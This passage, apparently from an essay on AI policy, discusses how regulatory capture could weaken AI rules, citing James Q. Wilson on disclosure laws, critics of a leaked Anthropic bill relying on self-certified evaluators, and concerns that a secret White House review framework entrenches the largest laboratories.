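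Capture may also produce rules that are too weak rather than too burdensome. Dranove and Jin cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that mandatory disclosure laws are hard to pass because millions of consumers share the benefits, while a few highly motivated sellers bear the costs and have more influence over regulators. Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill, which provided for self-certified evaluators, mostly feared this kind of capture.

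Negotiation between officials and individual companies would not solve the problem either, because large developers have the lobbyists and the access to officials. Stan reports that the organisations asking the White House to publish its review framework think the secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. A smaller developer can at least read a public bill and object to a clause before it becomes law.
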